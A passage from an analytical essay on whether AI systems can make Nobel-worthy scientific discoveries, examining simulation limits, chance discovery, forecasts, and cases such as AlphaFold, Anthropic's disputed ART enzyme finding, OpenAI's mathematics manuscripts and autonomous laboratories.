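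Simonton treats testing as a separate step that every creative idea needs. The test can be direct, as in a laboratory experiment, or indirect, as in a thought experiment, where the scientist checks the idea against a mental model of the world. A machine without a laboratory can perform only indirect tests. If its model of the world is wrong about the point being tested, it cannot detect the error.

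Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize, thinks a discovery takes more than producing an answer. In Grove (2026), *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, he compares an AI that does this with the Vikings, who reached America centuries before Columbus without changing the world. In his view, someone also has to understand which answer is right, confirm it in the laboratory and make others see why it matters. Hell gives no strong reason why software could not do the first and last, but a machine that only reasons would have to leave the laboratory work to others.

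The amount of work that remains after an idea is proposed varies from one discovery to the next. For PCR, the proposal was most of the achievement, and Mullis got from his first failed experiment to a working one in about three months. By contrast, Weiss thought of his gravitational-wave detector more than forty years before LIGO detected any gravitational waves.

### When a simulation can replace an experiment

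A simulation can replace an experiment if scientists know the equations that govern the system, know its starting state well enough, and have enough computing power. Hopfield's network met all three conditions trivially because it existed only as a calculation. Engineers also rely on simulation when they work with well-understood materials.

Particle physicists know their equations unusually well, but they do not replace the collider with simulation. According to Grosso and colleagues, a detailed simulation of one collision in a detector takes 1 to 10 seconds, and a thorough analysis may need one to ten billion of them, which would take about 30 to 3,000 years on a single processor. Trained models can imitate the full simulation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, though physicists then have to check that the imitation has the right statistics. Physicists use these simulations to learn what known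 physics predicts, so that they can see whether real collisions differ. An unknown particle cannot appear in a simulation that leaves it out. If the simulation describes the detector badly, physicists may also mistake the error for a discovery.

Sometimes scientists know the equations but don't have enough computing power to solve them. An exact description of *n* quantum particles with two states each generally takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists instead use approximations that often work very well, but they need experiments to find out where the approximations fail.

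Chaotic systems are hard for a different reason. In such a system, a small error *δ* in the starting state grows roughly as *δ*e<sup>*λt*</sup>, where *λ* measures how chaotic the system is. The error reaches an unacceptable size *Δ* after a time

*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

Each tenfold improvement in the precision with which the starting state is measured adds only 2.3/*λ* to this time. Amodei gives the example of three bodies orbiting one another. He thinks even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict their motion only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

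Much of biology and medicine has no usable equations. Fleming could not have calculated that one mould's product would kill staphylococci and leave white blood cells unharmed, and no one could derive it from basic physics now. A model trained on past measurements can fill some of these gaps, as AlphaFold does for the shapes of proteins. But such a model may predict well without containing the underlying law. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* describes a study in which a model learned to predict how a planet orbits its star but could not reproduce the physical laws responsible. Such a model can probably replace experiments similar to those it learned from, but it is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where an experiment is most likely to produce a surprise.

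### Accidents and broad searches

Simonton's formula for creativity, *c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), helps to explain why accidents are hard to plan. Here *p* is the chance of having the idea, *u* is its usefulness, and *v* is advance knowledge of that usefulness. For a purely accidental discovery, Simonton sets *p* and *v* to zero, so *c* is close to its maximum when *u* is close to 1. His example is Fleming, who would never have let a mould into his culture on purpose and had no reason to think it would help. A machine that chose experiments by how promising they looked would never have introduced the mould either.

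Zero is probably too low for penicillin. Simonton's reason for setting *v* to zero is that nobody then knew moulds could act against bacteria, but Roberts, Tyndall and others had reported it in the 1870s. A well-read bacteriologist in 1928 had a small chance of trying moulds deliberately, and a small chance is very different from none. If each try has a probability *p* of hitting on the right experiment, the probability of hitting on it at least once in *N* independent tries is

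1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If *p* is one in 100,000, a scientist who makes 100 tries has about a 0.1 per cent chance of success, while a machine that makes 100,000 tries has a 63 per cent chance. If *p* is zero, the machine has no chance however many tries it makes. *p* is zero when the experiment is not among the options, for example because nobody has included the lighting as a variable, or when the laboratory lacks the tool.

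Broad searches have already replaced luck in some important cases, but they require many more measurements. Cristianini points out in *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* that researchers found the malaria drug artemisinin and the early antibacterial drug Prontosil by systematically screening many candidates, and that both discoveries led to Nobel Prizes. Those researchers had to test their candidates physically. When *v* is near zero, a computer has no good way to rank the candidates beforehand, so 100,000 tries may require 100,000 experiments. If each experiment also has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the one real discovery will be among about a thousand false ones.

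A machine's tries would also probably not be independent. In Simonton's formula, *p* is specific to each thinker, and thousands of copies of one model may all tend to produce the same ideas and miss the same unlikely one. Grove reports a related worry from a July 2026 meeting of laureates and young scientists, that teams using language models trained on the same data often ended up tackling similar questions in similar ways. Researchers might reduce the problem by using several different models or adding random choices. Simonton draws a similar lesson from the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that no single search method works best on every problem.

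### How much faster research could become

Even a machine that never had a useful idea of its own might speed up discovery by doing the reading, planning and analysis faster. The gain depends on how much of a project consists of physical work, such as growing cells or building equipment. If physical work takes a share *w* of the total time and a machine does everything else *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

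1 ÷ [*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*].

Suppose that physical work takes 40 per cent of a project's time and nobody can speed it up. A machine that thinks ten times faster than people would make the project 2.2 times faster, and one that thinks instantly would make it only 2.5 times faster (1/0.4 = 2.5). If the instant machine also plans well enough to halve the number of experiments, physical work falls to 20 per cent of the original time and the project becomes 5 times faster.

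| Physical work as a share of the project | Instant thinking | Instant thinking and half the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times faster | 20 times faster |
| 40% | 2.5 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 80% | 1.25 times faster | 2.5 times faster |

These shares are illustrations, and the true figure differs enormously between a mathematical proof and a clinical trial. Still, they suggest that once the thinking is fast, choosing better experiments helps more than speeding up the thinking further. The chemist Omar Yaghi told the meeting that ChatGPT had helped his laboratory choose better experiments. Making a particular kind of crystal used to take a team three to ten years. After his group described its methods to the program, most of its suggestions were obvious, but the chemists would never have thought of a few of them. After three rounds of experiments over two weeks, they had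 a crystal more ordered than any previously reported. This is one scientist's account of one success, so it does not show how often such advice helps.

Some physical work takes a fixed amount of time. Marshall and Warren's trial tested whether ulcers came back within a year, and better planning could not have shortened that year. A machine with enough laboratories and patients could run many such trials at once, which would increase the number of discoveries without making any one of them arrive sooner. Running experiments at the same time would not help when each one depends on the result of the last.

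Amodei makes a similar distinction. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that it could make major biological discoveries at least ten times faster, so that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one. Both would mean progress at least a hundred times faster than now, but he thinks a single year is too short for enough experiments that build on one another.

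He bases his case for a tenfold gain on the history of biology. He says that a few people make most of the major discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. He also thinks that many discoveries could have come years earlier, and that successful projects are often small ones that few people believed in. His main example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. By his account, biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

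This evidence is weaker than it looks. Scientists who have made one discovery find it easier to get money and equipment for the next, so repeated success need not reflect skill. Small projects that failed have left few records. In the CRISPR case, biologists in the 1980s had seen only odd repeats in bacterial DNA, and no experiment showed that these were part of a defence system until 2007. Some of the 25 years was therefore spent on necessary measurements, although a better-read scientist might well have had them done sooner.

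### Forecasts of a Nobel-level discovery

In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony's AI research company, challenged researchers to build an AI that could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. His Nobel Turing Challenge requires the machine to work with little or no human help, from choosing the question to analysing the data. Other scientists have since made their own forecasts, which Scientific American and Grove report.

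| Who | Goal or forecast | The AI's access to experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroaki Kitano | A Nobel-worthy discovery by 2050 | Plans them |
| Ross King, an organiser of the challenge | Almost certain, in perhaps 10 or 50 years | Plans them |
| Sam Rodriques, head of the research laboratory FutureHouse | A Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030 at the latest | Designs and performs them |
| Dario Amodei | Major biological discoveries at least ten times faster | Directs people and robots |
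| Michael Levitt, chemistry laureate | All experiments automatic in less than ten years | Robots perform them |
| Craig Mello, medicine laureate | AI might eventually run whole research programmes | Better still if installed in a robot |

None of these people forecasts that a machine without access to experiments will make a great discovery. Amodei agrees with biologists who say that AI cannot improve bad data by analysing them, but he replies that his AI would work as a "virtual biologist" that gets better data by running experiments. The information argument therefore applies to people who expect a similar result from a computer that only reads and calculates, but not to most of the optimistic forecasts.

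The forecasts have other weaknesses. Rodriques thinks the likeliest fields are materials science and diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. A new material by 2030 is easier to imagine than a treatment for Alzheimer's, because patients decline slowly and a convincing trial may take years. Rodriques and Amodei are also predicting the future of systems that their own organisations build. The prizes will not soon show whether the forecasts were right, since laureates have waited 16 to 18 years on average after publishing. A discovery made in 2030 might not win until the late 2040s, and the award would go to people because the rules do not allow a machine to win.

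Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI bases his doubts on a test of 57 AI agents. They completed individual research tasks about 70 per cent of the time, but a whole project, from idea to report, only about 1 per cent of the time. If each step succeeds independently 70 per cent of the time, a project of 13 steps succeeds with probability 0.7<sup>13</sup>, or about 1 per cent. If each step succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the project would succeed about half the time. Real failures are not independent, but the calculation shows how sharply the score for whole projects can rise as individual steps become more reliable. The agents tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so their score is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

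The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati objects that AI systems learn about the world only through the data people give them. He thinks this will make it hard for them to ask fresh questions, and he calls it hype to talk of a machine making a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists. Yaghi is confident that people will stay ahead because they cope with chaos more flexibly than computers, and he does not expect AI to matter more than people in prize-winning research during his lifetime. Neither specifies what a machine would have to do to prove him wrong. Kambhampati's objection should at least weaken if machines begin to collect their own data.

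Walter Gilbert, who shared the 1980 chemistry prize, has more specific reasons for doubt. He says that big discoveries happen when an experiment produces something beyond the scientist's hypothesis, and that language models learn from papers that contain errors and invented results. His point about the papers strengthens the information argument, because errors reduce what the stored data can reveal. His claim about big discoveries is too sweeping, because four of the nine science prizes from 2024 to 2026 involved no important accident. It is still a good objection to a machine that never runs experiments, but one that does run them will also get unexpected results, and Gilbert gives no reason to think it would ignore them.

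## What AI has found from existing texts and data

AI systems have already produced useful results without running experiments. For each result, it helps to separate the system's contribution, the earlier work it relied on, and the check that followed.

| Case | What the machine inferred | What it relied on | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | The shapes of proteins | Published structures and gene sequences | Comparison with structures that experimenters had just solved |
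| Google's AI co-scientist | How some bacterial DNA spreads between species | Published papers | Experiments that the researchers had already done |
| Anthropic's enzyme system | That an enzyme, a partner gene and repeated DNA belong together | Public DNA databases and a published infection experiment | Laboratory tests of part of the claim |
| OpenAI's mathematics | Proofs | Published mathematics | Proof-checking software, for many of the results |
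| Hubble archive search | Which images showed unusual objects | Stored telescope images | Two astronomers looked at the candidates |

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the order of the amino acids, and gives each part of the prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100.

AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, an evolutionary change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that vary together are probably close to each other. A neural network combines this evidence with what it learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from 1971, so AlphaFold depends on half a century of X-ray and microscope work. The order of the amino acids largely determines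 a protein's shape, so much of the information needed to predict the shape was already available, but nobody could extract it.

The strongest evidence comes from a blind test called CASP, which researchers have held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved but not yet published, and give entrants only the amino acid sequences. John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that AlphaFold's median backbone error in the 2020 test was 0.096 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 0.28 nanometres for the next best method. Entrants could not have looked up the answers, so this is much better evidence than a test on published structures.

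AlphaFold's prediction for one CASP protein also helped researchers interpret old X-ray data. Andrei Lupas and his colleagues in Germany had failed for about ten years to work out the protein's structure from these data, because X-ray data lack the phases needed to do so. With the prediction as a starting point, they solved the structure in about half an hour.

AlphaFold is less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also does poorly on parts of proteins that have no fixed shape and on proteins that switch between two shapes. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested it in 2024 on seven shape-switching proteins that were not in its training data, and it found both shapes for only one. Its confidence score is helpful but not always right. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray measurements in 2023 and found large errors in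 about 10 per cent of the parts with the highest confidence scores.

AlphaFold does not seem to have replaced the experimental measurement of protein structures. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind cites, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of laboratory that adopts a new tool early, but predictions can also lead to more experiments. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna used AlphaFold to predict that a sperm protein called Tmem81 joins two others to help sperm attach to eggs. The researchers then had to remove the gene from fish and mice to show that males without it were infertile.

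### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Unlike AlphaFold, which answers one kind of question, Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is meant to propose hypotheses on almost any scientific subject. Its agents, built on the language model Gemini, suggest ideas, criticise them and rank them against one another.

José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London tried it on a question whose answer they had found but not published. They had wanted to know why certain pieces of DNA that move between bacteria turn up in many different species. Each piece can make its own protein shell but not the tail that a virus uses to get its DNA into a cell. After years of experiments, the team had found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which species the DNA can enter.

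The researchers gave the system a page of background and some references. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first was the same as their own.

New Scientist then reported that the references included the team's own 2023 paper, which had shown that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell, but they later discovered that the shells can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have reached the right answer because it overlooked the supposed restriction that had held the researchers back. Penadés told the magazine that everything was already in print in separate pieces, which the system had put together.

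If that is right, the machine did what a careful reader could have done with the microwave background in 1964. This is a real contribution, though smaller than the first headlines implied. The researchers also helped unintentionally, because they knew which question had an interesting answer and which papers were relevant, while a scientist starting a project knows neither. A single success also does not show how often the system's top hypothesis is wrong. Google's other early examples included drugs for liver scarring, but Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that these drugs were already well known to act against scarring.

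### The disputed enzyme system

Anthropic gave its agents a more open task. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reports that the company's model Claude found a previously unknown system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists usually search for them with software that sorts genes by features chosen in advance. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that this software misses any oddity outside those features. Human experts can spot such oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. The Anthropic researchers wanted to know whether a language model could do both.

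*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours, narrowed them down to about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on 20. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* adds that the agents had instructions to look for unknown partner genes beside the enzyme, with no mention of repeated DNA. One agent sent another to check the stretch of DNA in front of an odd group of these genes. The second agent loaded it as a plain string of the letters A, C, G and T and noted that the same short motif recurred. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for anything similar.

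This fits Yaqub's Mertonian type, because the agents found the sort of thing they were looking for by a route nobody had planned. It is also evidence that a machine can notice things its builders did not tell it to look for. However, repeated text is probably an easy oddity for a language model to notice. Yoon and colleagues traced the agent's behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

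The enzyme was already known from unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. The combination of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats seemed to be new, and Anthropic named it ART. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, but the gaps between the repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins are missing.

Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found that the array produces a set of short RNAs. In earlier measurements of a virus that infects staphylococci, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of all the RNA copied from the virus's DNA fifteen minutes after infection, so the array probably has a function.

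Nobody yet knows what ART does. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and the work has not been peer-reviewed. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. ART is therefore at about the stage CRISPR had reached in the 1980s, when biologists knew only that the repeats existed.

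A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for years and sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He says the group used the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic credits its AI with finding. Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude. He told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that Claude had access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages, and that the two groups had found the same genes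 in the same viruses, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026).

Mestre does not claim to know whether Claude used his work. Anthropic says that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team cannot see those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished research.

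The transcripts of the agents' work are the best evidence for Anthropic's side, since they show an agent finding the repeats by reading the DNA. But they don't quite settle the matter, because a model that had learned something about these viruses in training might be more likely to look in the right place, or to think what it saw worth reporting, without any sign of this in the transcript. Researchers could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything. If that model also found the array, the leak would not be needed to explain the discovery.

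According to Sabah, Mestre also told Anadolu that "autonomous discovery" was the wrong description because people had chosen a narrow problem and experts had prepared the dataset. This objection does not depend on a leak and seems fair, but most doctoral students also work on narrow problems that others chose, with data that experts prepared. Claude's 21 hours should not be compared with Mestre's four years, because Claude's search only turned up a candidate, while Mestre had also been studying the system. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for a similar search.

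The dispute is more about who deserves credit than about whether the array exists. If the two groups worked independently, each finding makes the other more believable. Noticing the repeats took no new measurements because the DNA was already in public databases, but learning what the repeats do will require them.

### Mathematics

Anthropic observes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where checking is fairly quick. Its main example is mathematics, where agents were solving several problems a month from those left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Checking a mathematical solution does not require growing cells or waiting for patients to recover.

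In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web reported that the manuscripts include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to prime numbers, and a proof for one special class of objects of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

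A long proof in ordinary prose can contain a gap that experts take months to find, and a language model can make a false step sound convincing. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked, no matter whether a person or a machine wrote it, or how fluently.

Even so, Lean checks a proof only against the statement somebody typed in. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every object of some kind has a certain property, but defines the objects so strictly that none exist. Lean will accept the proof, because a claim about every member of an empty set is true. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, though this is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

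Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers, which was useful because the papers were hard to find, but it had not proved the results itself. Scripps News reports that mathematicians also questioned OpenAI's originality after its more recent claim, much as Mestre questioned Anthropic's.

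Mathematics is the clearest case of discovery without measurement. The truth of a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations does not depend on how real fluids behave, though experiments are needed to show how well the equations describe a particular fluid. Krauss's count suggests that only a small part of Nobel-winning work resembles mathematics in not needing measurement.

### Overlooked objects in telescope archives

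Telescopes record far more than astronomers have time to look at, so their archives can contain unusual objects that nobody has noticed. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used a program called AnomalyMatch to search almost 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope. A person labels a few images as ordinary or unusual, the program ranks the rest, and the person corrects its mistakes to improve it. The search itself took about two and a half days.

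The two astronomers then looked at the highest-ranked images and confirmed more than 1,300 unusual objects. Over 800 of them were missing from the scientific literature, according to NASA's announcement in January 2026. Most belonged to rare types that astronomers already knew, such as merging galaxies and galaxies whose gravity bends the light of others behind them. A few dozen did not fit any existing class, which makes them the most interesting for the question of surprise. But an image alone may not show whether an object is of a new kind or a familiar one seen from an unusual angle.

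An older case shows both the value and the possible limits of archives. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer, his student David Narkevic and their colleagues reported a burst of radio waves lasting less than five thousandths of a second. They found it in recordings that the Parkes telescope in Australia had made in 2001 for another purpose. It was the first known fast radio burst, and it seemed to come from far outside our galaxy. Three years later, other astronomers began to find somewhat similar signals in the Parkes recordings. These signals clearly came from Earth, which cast doubt on the original burst.

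Searching the same archive further could not easily have settled this. Astronomers became much more confident after they detected another four distant bursts, reported in 2013. Emily Petroff and her colleagues installed a monitor for radio interference, tested the observatory's microwave ovens, and in 2015 traced the earthly signals to them. The ovens gave off a short pulse when someone opened the door before they had finished. A machine searching the archive could have found both kinds of signal, but the archive did not record when anyone opened an oven.

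### Asking for discoveries that people have already made

Announcements of AI successes, like histories of prizes, leave out the failures. A better test is whether a machine can find a discovery that people have already made, provided it has not seen the answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs*, tried this with new uses for existing drugs. They used a medical database of 15.4 million items, such as drugs, genes and diseases, with about 200 million links between them. They asked 1,529 questions, such as which drugs treat a certain condition, and picked out the most surprising correct answers with help from language models and six human experts. They then removed links from the database so that a model could reach these answers only by indirect routes.

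To measure surprise, they gave each set of hidden answers a score,

score = *αR* + *βN* + *γS*,

where *R* is how relevant the hidden answers are to the question, *N* is how much they add to the known answers, and *S* is how hard they are to predict from the known ones. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* came from the experts' judgements. Their example of a surprising answer is Journavx, a painkiller approved in 2025 that blocks a sodium channel in pain-sensing nerves instead of acting on the same target as opioids.

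The best language models retrieved known answers well, but nearly all the models did badly at finding the surprising ones. The hidden answers were established medical facts, so they may have been in some models' training data. That would normally raise the scores, so it can't explain the poor result. The questions had only about four correct answers on average, so there was usually just one hidden answer to find. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

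A stricter test uses only text from before the discovery. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did this in 2019 with a much simpler language model, which they trained on the summaries of 3.3 million papers, mostly about materials. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers ranked materials by how close their names were to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. The closeness of two lists **a** and **b** is

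cos *θ* = **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

They then retrained the model several times, each time using only papers published up to a different earlier year. On average, the 50 materials it ranked highest were about eight times as likely as others to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. That is impressive for a program with no knowledge of physics, but it predicted what chemists would study, which is easier than predicting what would work. Chemists also tend to study materials that resemble the ones they know.

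In neuroscience, researchers have tested whether language models can predict results rather than topics. Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues took summaries of papers published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with altered findings. Language models chose the true version 81 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for human experts. Some of the same researchers then trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, so it could not have read the 2023 papers, and it did about as well as the experts. Choosing between two given results is still much easier than thinking of the experiment, and the difference would matter most for a discovery like X-rays, where nobody had thought to ask the question.

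Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a far harder version, in which researchers would train a model on text written up to 1911 and see whether it can produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers have begun to build models that could be used for tests like this. The Ranke-4B family, from a group at the University of Zurich, includes a model trained only on text from before 1914.

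Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old texts is difficult. A scanned book may carry its original date but have a modern introduction, and library records often give the wrong year. If 0.01 per cent of an 80-billion-token training set were misdated, it would contain 8 million misdated tokens, or roughly sixty books' worth. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a model called talkie on text from before 1931, and found that an early version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

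Knowledge of later discoveries can also leak into a model after its initial training on old texts. Developers often use a modern model to teach it how to hold a conversation, and the modern model's training data includes those discoveries. Users can also reveal them through their questions. Someone who tells a model trained on texts up to 1911 to think about whether a falling person feels gravity has already given it one of Einstein's best ideas.

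A failure would also be hard to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on, so a model trained on it might miss relativity only because it was weak. Researchers can partly address this by testing the model on easier problems from the same period to gauge its ability, and by including false theories among the questions to check whether its answers follow whatever the questioner suggests.

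### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists also want to predict what happens in a cell when they switch a gene on or off. A good enough model could replace many experiments, and several groups have tried to build one by training large neural networks on measurements from millions of cells. These models are a useful test of how far existing data can replace new measurements.

Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such models with very simple methods in 2025. In one test, they used an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models saw all the single changes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The simple method just adds the two separate effects:

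*y*<sub>AB</sub> = *y*<sub>A</sub> + *y*<sub>B</sub> − *y*<sub>0</sub>,

where each *y* is the activity of some gene on a logarithmic scale, with A changed, with B changed or with neither changed (*y*<sub>0</sub>). If the activity is normally 5, rises to 6 with A and to 7 with B, the method predicts 8 with both.

All seven models had larger errors than this sum. In a second test, the models predicted the effect of changing a gene whose effect was not in their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response to changing the other genes.

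The sum cannot predict when a pair of genes will do something that neither gene's effect would suggest, though, because it assumes that the two genes do not affect each other. Biologists would most like to know about those pairs, but the neural networks were no better at identifying them than a method that always predicted no change from a normal cell.

Some researchers think this comparison was unfair to the neural networks. Changing one gene leaves most others nearly as they were, so a method that always predicts the average can score well while missing the few genes that respond. Henry Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that common scoring methods have this fault, and reported that some neural networks beat the average when the score gives more weight to genes that respond. They are probably right that the scoring matters, but a model would have to do much better than predicting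 the average before a biologist could safely skip the experiment.

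## Whether AI-run laboratories notice unexpected results

Predicting an experiment's result is still a poor substitute for running it, at least in biology. An autonomous laboratory can run experiments and, like any laboratory, will sometimes produce odd results by accident. Whether anyone notices them depends largely on what the designers told the software to pursue and which sensors they installed.

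### How the loop works

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes the cycle that most autonomous laboratories repeat. People choose an objective, such as making as much of a chemical as possible. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict how each possible experiment would turn out. The software picks an experiment and translates it into instructions for robots, which carry it out. Instruments measure the result, and the software updates the model.

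*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the choice of experiment as a sum. The software picks the experiment with the highest value of

*U* + *ηI* − *λ* × cost − *κ* × risk,

where *U* is the expected progress towards the objective, *I* is the information the experiment should provide, and *η*, *λ* and *κ* are weights. If *η* is zero, the software pursues only the objective. A larger *η* makes it try experiments whose results are hard to predict. But *I* counts only information about a particular set of unknowns, and people normally decide what goes into that set. If it contains only the effect of each gene on the yield, then learning that a gene's product kills bacteria adds nothing to the sum.

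King grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system runs and interprets experiments by itself, but people choose the question and the range of possible experiments. At level 5, a system would also identify important problems and create new concepts and methods. He thinks no existing system matches the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

### A yield of zero

An imaginary case from 2026 shows how an autonomous laboratory could miss a discovery. The laboratory is engineering bacteria to produce a valuable chemical. Its robots give the bacteria plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that carry extra genes, and measure how much of the chemical the bacteria make. The software uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries designs and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward, in this case a higher yield.

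One of the plasmids happens to code for a powerful new antibiotic. It kills all the bacteria, so the yield is zero, and the software learns to avoid similar designs. After some months the laboratory delivers the high-yield recipe its owners wanted, but nobody learns about the antibiotic.

Software that optimizes only yield can miss an unexpected result, partly because dead bacteria and healthy bacteria that make none of the chemical both score zero. The laboratory may well have measured how cloudy each culture was, which shows roughly how many bacteria it contained, but the software doesn't use that measurement. It also learns to avoid designs similar to those that scored zero, which makes the result less likely to recur. The biologists whom Dunbar recorded became much more willing to change their theories once a surprise had recurred.

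A laboratory can also miss an unexpected result because it lacks the right sensor. If it measured only the chemical, no analysis of its records could show that the bacteria had died. That gap is easy to fill by measuring cloudiness, but others are harder to foresee. A by-product might glow at a wavelength that the camera does not detect, and nobody would have had a reason to buy a different camera.

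If the laboratory stored the cloudiness readings, someone can find the dead cultures years later with better software. If it never took the readings, a frozen sample of each culture might help, because someone could still test it.

The example shows that an autonomous laboratory could discard a discovery, but not how often this happens. Very few plasmids designed for some other purpose would code for a useful antibiotic. A busy graduate student might also have thrown away the dead culture.

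### What such laboratories have found

The table lists some of the best-known autonomous systems, together with two results that attracted attention in 2026.

| System | What it was looking for | What it found | Anything nobody was seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | The genes behind particular yeast enzymes | Some of those genes | None reported |
| A-Lab | Ways to make chosen inorganic compounds | 36 of the compounds, after a correction | None reported |
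| Robin, with human experimenters | A treatment for a common cause of blindness | A candidate drug and a possible mechanism | Arguably, a gene linked to the drug's effect |
| Catalyst robots | Better catalysts for converting carbon dioxide | Measurements of 30 catalysts in two hours | None reported |

King and his colleagues built Adam, which he describes as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Biologists knew of some yeast enzymes without knowing which genes coded for them. Adam used a logical model of yeast's chemistry to identify candidate genes, grew yeast strains that lacked them, measured how well each strain grew, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. The findings were new to science, but each answered a question that could already be expressed in Adam's logic. If a strain had grown normally but turned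 an odd colour, the colour would not have affected those probabilities.

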